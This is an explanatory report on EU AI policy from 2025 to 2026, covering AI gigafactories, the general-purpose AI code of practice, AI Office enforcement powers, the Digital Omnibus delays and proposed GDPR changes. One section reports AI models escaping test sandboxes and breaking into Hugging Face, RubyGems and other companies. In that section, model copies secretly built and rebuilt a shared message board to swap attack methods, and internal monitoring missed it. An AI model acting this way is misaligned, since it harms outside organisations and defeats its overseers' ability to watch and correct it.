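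The public share is less suited to training than the project's name suggests. At a medium-sized site, half of it goes to ready-made AI services for users such as public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and the consortium only has to provide public users with that many "on a best-efforts basis". A research group that wants to train a large model could therefore have to wait for paying customers to finish.

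The existing AI factories might do much of this work for public services and small companies at lower risk. The case for gigafactories is stronger for a few companies that want to train the largest models in Europe and cannot get enough capacity elsewhere. The size of the centres matters more to these companies than the public share, and the public order is useful to them mainly because it helps get the centres built.

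### Dependence on American chips

The EU depends on other countries for more than 80% of its digital technology, according to Commission figures published on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The gigafactory rules address part of that dependence. A company under EU control must lead each consortium. Its staff or the host's must run the critical systems inside the EU, and the site's operational data must stay there under EU jurisdiction. A public body must approve changes of ownership and any sensitive contracts with foreign users.

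*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the gigafactories' chips will still be American. The Commission has letters of intent with the American chip makers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Bidders need a credible plan for European software, which should be running within four years of opening, but European chips are only encouraged in the second phase. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the requirement for the most powerful processors was pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

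The Commission has little choice but to rely on foreign chips if it wants competitive centres this decade, because no European company sells a comparable chip for training large models. The rules therefore protect Europe better against foreign court orders for data than against foreign restrictions on chip exports. The protection against court orders is also incomplete, because large customers such as American cloud companies can run their own part of a site without meeting the sovereignty conditions. They are still subject to user screening.

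European AI companies broadly support the gigafactory project. The European AI Forum, which says it represents more than 3,000 of them, backed the project in a March 2026 letter on how to keep the gigafactories under European control, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*.

Investors' influence has also drawn criticism. In a Tech Policy Press article on private money in Europe's AI policy, the researcher Leevi Saari uses the phrase "inversion of conditionality" to describe a state that no longer attaches conditions to its money, while private financiers attach conditions to theirs. The phrase does not fully fit the gigafactory contracts, which do contain public conditions. It better fits the wider bargain, in which the EU and national governments together would normally pay for at most about a third of a site's equipment, and the Commission was promising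 investors lighter rules in the same months it asked them for €150 billion.

### Electricity and growth capital

At full size, the seven sites would need at least 930 megawatts. Running at full load all year, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the electricity that France exported in 2024. Europe as a whole can supply that, but there are local difficulties because each site needs a large grid connection and often a lot of water for cooling. Alexandre (2026) reports in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars* that the centre at Móra la Nova would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, and that environmental groups and a trade union have formed a campaign to stop it. High power prices would also raise the cost of the computing that European sites try to sell in competition with American companies.

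Europe also has a shortage of growth capital, which computing time does not solve. A start-up that trains a good model at a gigafactory still needs money to hire staff and find customers for years before it makes a profit. The EIB's programme to address this, TechEU, is meant to provide €70 billion in equity, loans and guarantees to technology companies by 2027. That is far more than the public money in the gigafactories, but it covers all of technology. Much of it is also lending, which suits a company with steady revenue better than one still developing its first model.

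## EU rules for general-purpose models, from the 2025 code to enforcement in 2026

The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models, which developers have had to follow since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models and impose fines. Shortly before then, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Meta and Google soon confirmed similar cases. The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but has not announced any fine, and lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

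### How the code of practice came about

The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* puts the number of experts at 13.

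The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had two commitments for all developers and another 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk. It had more precise reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators (measurable targets). This gave companies more freedom in how they comply but left the AI Office with fewer fixed targets to check. The final code, with ten commitments on safety, came out on 10 July 2025. It was more than two months late, which left companies about three weeks to study it before their duties began.

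Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply to every developer. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

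The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting models, and the copyright chapter helps developers write the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires. These two chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

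The chapter turns the main idea of the Seoul commitments, risk thresholds with safeguards attached, into a procedure that a regulator can inspect. For example, a developer that thinks its next model might help criminals attack a power company needs a written framework before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that this framework must cover when the developer will test the model, how it will reduce the risks and who is responsible.

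The developer then works out how the harm could happen. For example, a group with little training might use the model to find flaws in a grid operator's software. The developer describes how such an attack would unfold, tests how well the model performs the necessary steps, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the findings from each part of this assessment inform the others. If the developer learns after release that customers use the model in unexpected ways, it should revise its estimate.

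The developer then compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it fixed in advance, which must be measurable, according to CSET. Based on this comparison, the company must decide whether to keep developing the model, sell it or use it, according to the code's text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Each company still sets its own criteria, as under the Seoul commitments. But a company that loosened a threshold to fit its newest model would now have to justify the change to the AI Office, whereas in Seoul it only promised to explain such changes publicly.

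Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this addresses longstanding concerns about companies assessing themselves. But a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on each model, where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

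Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

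### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. IBM and Mistral AI had agreed to the Seoul commitments but never published a framework for severe risks. The safety chapter would require one from them only if they develop a model with systemic risk.

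xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection has some merit, because the Act does not mention five-day deadlines or outside evaluators for every major risk. But lawmakers had deliberately left such details to the code, and Meta can propose its own way to comply. Bertuzzi reported that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

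Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act still applies to them if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only hold informal talks with developers about their duties. Since August it "can compel", as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts it. The Act gives it these powers:

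| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company risks a fine for breaking the rules, refusing to take corrective measures, or giving incomplete information. This should make questions from the AI Office harder to ignore than questions from the British and American safety institutes, which rely on companies' consent.

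The AI Office plans to start with regular talks with developers and to use these formal powers when the talks are not enough. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls the talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the "first tool of choice". Talks have some advantages for a new regulator, because the companies know far more about their models than it does and may share more in a conversation than in a formal reply. However, the public learns very little about what companies agree to in private.

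The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these numbers in reply to a question in Parliament, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The office is a Commission department, not an agency with its own published budget, so its staff numbers are a better guide to its capacity than any spending figure.

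Outsiders supply some of the missing expertise. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, and the office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. According to the same notice, the office also helps supervise some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

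### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 developers received one, according to an Agence Europe report cited in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The questions concerned how developers protect their models against security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

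The Commission did not name the recipients of the requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission has separately contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act.

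### The models that got out

By then the AI Office had a difficult case. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to get the answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes what two OpenAI employees later told a security conference. Separate copies of the models had turned an internal software-distribution tool into a shared message board, where they posted working attack methods for each other. OpenAI cleared the board and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring had caught none of this, and the behaviour came to light only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage.

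According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four such cases. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies after finding information online and guessing login details that it took to be part of the test.

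In September, outside researchers revealed two older incidents involving OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). In May, agents had got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in Ruby. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. In the other incident, agents occupied a disused German wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them to each other.

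| Case | Became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RubyGems | September | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Yes |
| Anthropic, first three organisations | Late July | Commission informed; formal report unconfirmed |
| Meta, one company | August | Unknown |
| Google, three companies | September | Unknown |

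### Whether the reporting duty applied

The duty to report very probably covered the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the rules. Küsters thinks this one probably fell outside them, but treats it as the work of an unreleased model and leaves out the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol.

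Küsters' argument is much stronger for incidents that involve only unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

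The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the main training run until the developer retires the model. One part of the Act supports this view by requiring a developer to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be long before release. The broad reading also suits the purpose of the rules, because developers often run their riskiest tests before they sell anything. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market. If a company challenges the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

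Another difficulty is deciding which incidents count as "serious". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Agents that fill an abandoned wiki with messages may have done none of these things. A hack is easier to classify because the code sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but Meta has not signed the code, so it only has to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

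OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no report on RubyGems. Euractiv also writes that OpenAI did not report the German wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI did report it and that the Commission would not say when. The public record does not show which account is right. The date of any report matters because, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they said anything publicly.

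Accounts also differ on how the Commission first heard of the July break-ins. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". But according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public. The official did not say whether Anthropic had filed a formal incident report.

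### What the AI Office did about the incidents

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, Foo) reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies when its powers took effect. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

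In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The August requests covered the same subjects, so it is unclear whether the office had taken a new step or Virkkunen was describing the earlier one.

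The Euronews report covers only the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's three cases. No known public record shows a request to Meta or Google about their incidents, but the AI Office does not publish a list of whom it has questioned. The Commission has not announced ordering access to a model, requiring a safeguard or restricting a product.

Its strongest powers are of limited use here. A recall takes a product off the market, so it does not affect a model still inside the company. Even for a released model, the developer can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out which other safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. Cutting off access would address how the models got out, but if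 the model were unreleased, a company could challenge the order on the same grounds it could use against the reporting duty.

Benifei thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, but not enough political backing, money or technical expertise. Even with clearer powers or more staff at the Office, a company could report only what it notices. OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board, and outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Küsters wants the Commission to state how developers should report incidents from tests before release, and draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

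## How the EU loosened its AI rules, February 2025 to July 2026

The EU began loosening its AI rules in February 2025, when the Commission gave up a proposal that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems six days before most of them were due to apply. It also moved machinery to a different law and eased some duties for mid-sized companies, but it banned "nudifier" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

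### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation under national law when a company's fault in building or using AI had harmed them. Such claims are hard to prove because the injured person rarely sees how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output unless the company disproved it.

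The Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit. The speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, since a work programme takes weeks to prepare. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the text, which is plausible because the proposal had made little progress in more than two years. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, objected that companies would now face 27 national liability systems.

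People with physical injuries lost the least from the withdrawal, because a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without fault. A patient hurt by faulty surgical software could rely on it. The revised directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by CV-screening software. EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that point to it, but the applicant still has to find those facts. The withdrawn directive would have offered a way to get them from the software's maker.

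### From "no pause" to a fixed delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied within days that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

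By then there were strong practical reasons for a delay. The European standards organisations had missed their April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's technical standards. Many governments had also failed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, according to Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents testing companies. Taidi told Armangau that without these authorities, the outside assessors that some products need could not start work (*European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

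The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, made the delay conditional. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they would start twelve months after that confirmation. If the confirmation never came, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A company selling hiring software might therefore have had only six months' notice of its deadline.

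Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept only the two final dates that the Commission had proposed. Fixed dates let companies plan, but job applicants may wait longer than necessary for protection. If the standards are ready in January 2027, the hiring duties would have started in July 2027 under the Commission's version, five months earlier than under the law. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

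Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the products in Annex I (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). More than a quarter of those taking part abstained, so support was less solid than it looks from the 57 votes against. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). If the process had taken another week, the original high-risk duties would have started to apply, at least briefly.

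### What the omnibus relaxed

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), relaxes the AI Act in these ways:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
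| "Safety component" | No express exclusions | Excludes functions such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure endangers people |
| Mid-sized companies | Same rules as large companies | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines |
| Simplified quality management | Only the smallest companies | All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies |
| Staff training | A "sufficient level" of AI knowledge | Measures to support learning, with no guaranteed level |
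| National sandboxes | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |

The largest exemption is for machinery. Makers of industrial robots will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add requirements to it that reflect those in the AI Act. If it does so properly and on time, the robots will have to be about as safe as under the original plan, and their makers will deal with one law instead of two. Nobody can tell whether the new requirements match the AI Act's until the Commission has written them.

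The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products. By August 2027 the Commission must identify which of the Act's duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection.

The new definition of a safety component is slightly narrower. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts AI that saves energy in a factory with AI that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down. The energy-saving system is not a safety component because its failure only makes the factory less efficient, but the overheating detector still is one. A manufacturer cannot avoid the duties that apply to safety components by calling a function "convenience" if its failure could hurt someone.

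The relief for mid-sized companies applies to firms with fewer than 750 employees that stay below certain financial limits. Their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, rather than the higher. A company with 500 employees and €100 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The maximum fine for banned practices is still the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

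Lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's proposals, including one to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they consider harmless. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that providers must still register these systems, but with less information. Without registration, outsiders would have had no easy way to discover which companies had exempted themselves.

### What the omnibus made stricter

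Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers tools built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if users can easily and repeatedly get such material from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider does not break the law just because its model can produce nudity. People who use AI at work break it only if they set out to make the banned material.

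The ban took effect about four months after the law did, although no technical standard defined a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard. Vague wording did not stop lawmakers when they considered the harm urgent and could describe it precisely. This weakens the claim that companies can never comply without standards. It does not show that the delay to the high-risk rules was unnecessary, because judging whether hiring software is accurate and fair enough is harder.

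The EU gave some providers more time to start marking AI-generated content, but less than the Commission had proposed. The 2024 Act required all providers to mark such content from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to give systems already on sale another six months, and lawmakers cut this to four, until 2 December 2026. (The Council of the EU described the extension as three months, which does not fit the dates.) Systems entering the market from 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

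The AI Office gained the most power. It alone now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible in some areas, including banking, policing and critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter company premises in the EU, copy records, order access to a system and make a company's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or almost €1.4 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

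Lawmakers promised the AI Office "adequate resources" for this work but did not name a sum, and many of its staff were already busy with general-purpose models.

### A CV-screening firm on 2 August 2026

Suppose that a firm with 60 employees puts its first CV-screening product on the market on 2 August 2026. The software ranks job applicants and includes a chatbot that interviews them and drafts replies. The firm and its customers would have had these duties under the old text and the new one:

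| Duty | 2024 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check data for bias, write documentation, allow human oversight | Before the first sale | Not before 2 December 2027 |
| Assess conformity, attach the CE mark and register | Before the first sale | Not before 2 December 2027 |
| Employers: assign trained people to oversee the software and inform workers | From first use | Not before 2 December 2027 |
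| Tell applicants that the chatbot is a machine | Yes | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated text | Yes | Yes, because the product is new |
| Avoid inferring applicants' emotions | Yes | Yes |
| Train the firm's own staff | To a sufficient level | Support learning, no set level |

The firm can also put off building a quality management system, which is expensive for a company its size. When it needs one, it can probably use the simplified version.

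The delay could become permanent for this product. The Act exempts systems first sold before a cutoff date, unless their design later changes significantly, and that date has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. A single sale before the cutoff is enough, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU specify that further units of the same type and model are exempt too. The firm could sell its first licence in August 2026 and thousands more in 2028 without ever doing a conformity assessment.

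The exemption has two limits. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030, and many products will lose the exemption through a major redesign, because software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for years. But the Act does not define the "significant" design change that ends the exemption, and firms now have a reason to keep an old model in use when a better one is available.

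One amendment could help applicants sooner. To find out whether the software ranks ethnic minorities lower, the firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly protects. The 2024 Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus allows this before the high-risk duties start and extends it to employers and to other AI systems. Anyone using the data must keep it secure, delete it after correcting the bias, and show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. However, the AI Act does not oblige the firm to look for bias until December 2027.

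### Why the EU changed course

The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay by citing the late standards and the missing national authorities, which is the best-documented cause. Without standards, the CV firm would have had to guess how to comply, and in some countries there was no authority to ask. But the Commission could have written its own common specifications in place of the standards, or lawmakers could have started with the duties that need no standard, such as telling workers that their employer uses the software.

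The EU also moved machinery to another law and lowered the fines that a company with 500 employees could face. These changes fit the simplification agenda that followed Draghi's report, and late standards do not explain them. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission proposed a pause two months later.

Lobbying probably mattered too, since the Commission went from ruling out a pause to proposing one within four months of the companies' letter. The companies had asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Armangau reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wanted a higher computing threshold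 for models with systemic risk. The omnibus did not change that threshold.

The US government pressured the EU over its digital rules throughout this period. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU and the US agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that hurt American technology companies. In late November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission had already published the omnibus by then, so Lutnick's demand cannot explain the proposal, though the earlier threats could have influenced it.

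The law's content suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. US complaints concentrated on digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, which the omnibus on AI does not change. The AI Act's most important rules for American developers, those for general-purpose models, stayed in place, and the AI Office gained the power to inspect the same companies' products. The trade dispute may have made delay more attractive to governments that wanted to avoid another conflict, but no public document shows how much weight they gave the dispute.

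On this evidence, the missing standards made some delay very hard to avoid, and the wish to help European industry probably determined the length of the delay and what else went into the law.

### Objections from both sides

Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Armangau that the whole package was "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That describes the final AI law poorly, because much of its relief goes only to small and mid-sized companies and it gives the largest developers a stronger supervisor. The criticism fits the package's other half, on personal data, better, because companies that hold a lot of data benefit most from looser data rules.

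Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for consumers in financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The GDPR already gives people rights against fully automated decisions, but a borrower has to suspect a problem before using them. The AI Act still lists credit scoring as high-risk and will require developers to test for bias before selling a system, but the EU has delayed that requirement.

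Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird also criticized the process, pointing out that the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessment and consultations. Lawmakers therefore had little evidence of how much companies would save, or of how much the delay would harm people whom a faulty system rejects. The hurry is understandable for the delay, which had a deadline of August 2026, but less so for permanent changes such as the one for machinery, which lawmakers could have put in a separate and slower proposal.

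Companies complained that the EU was doing too little. In July 2026, Politico reported that many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies it interviewed found the wider simplification programme too slow and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Martynas Barysas of the employers' group BusinessEurope said the work was "drowning in the inertia" of low-level talks. This criticism does not fit the AI omnibus well, since it took eight months from proposal to law, far less than the original Act. The Commission can also address CCIA's complaint about the computing threshold more simply, by changing the threshold through a delegated act.

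The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a similar criticism of the law in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only gained time. This is largely right for the CV-screening firm, whose duties in December 2027 will be the same as those it would have faced in August 2026, apart from some simpler paperwork. It is less true for makers of machinery or for mid-sized companies, whose rules did change.

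It is harder to say whether the duties are excessive, because nobody has had to comply with them yet. The delay means the EU will have no experience with the high-risk rules until 2028. If companies ask for another postponement before then, both sides will again have to rely on forecasts.

### The separate proposal on data and the GDPR

On the same day as the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed a second law, which would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Trade unions, consumer organisations and digital-rights groups called the plans the greatest step backwards for digital rights in EU history, as Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, recalls. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and it differs a good deal from the proposal:

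| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrower definition | Same definition as now, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
| Training and running AI | Allowed on the basis of "legitimate interest" | Also allowed, with safeguards and a right to object |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice made once in the browser | No browser setting, but more cookies need no consent |
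| Incident reports | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country |

"Legitimate interest" is one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data without consent. A company relying on it has to show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Many AI developers already use this ground for training, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The Council's text would settle the dispute by allowing this (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), although each company would still have to weigh the interests in its own case. The CV-screening firm might then be able to train its software on past applications without asking the applicants.

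Governments had opposed this clause six months earlier, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The digital-rights network EDRi fears that the clause would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable (*The Digital Omnibus*). The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, calls the clarification "welcome and necessary".

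A clear rule would help small developers that cannot afford a long court case. But the right to object protects people only if they know that a company is using their data, and someone who applied for a job five years ago probably doesn't. The Commission's version contained an unconditional right to object. The Council's text refers instead to the GDPR's general right, which a company can override on compelling grounds, so it may protect people less on this point.

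The Council is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health. Under the new exception, developers may not deliberately collect it for training, and they must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the system's answers and away from third parties. CVs often mention an illness or membership of a religious group, so a firm that trains on them may struggle to argue that it collected such data by accident.

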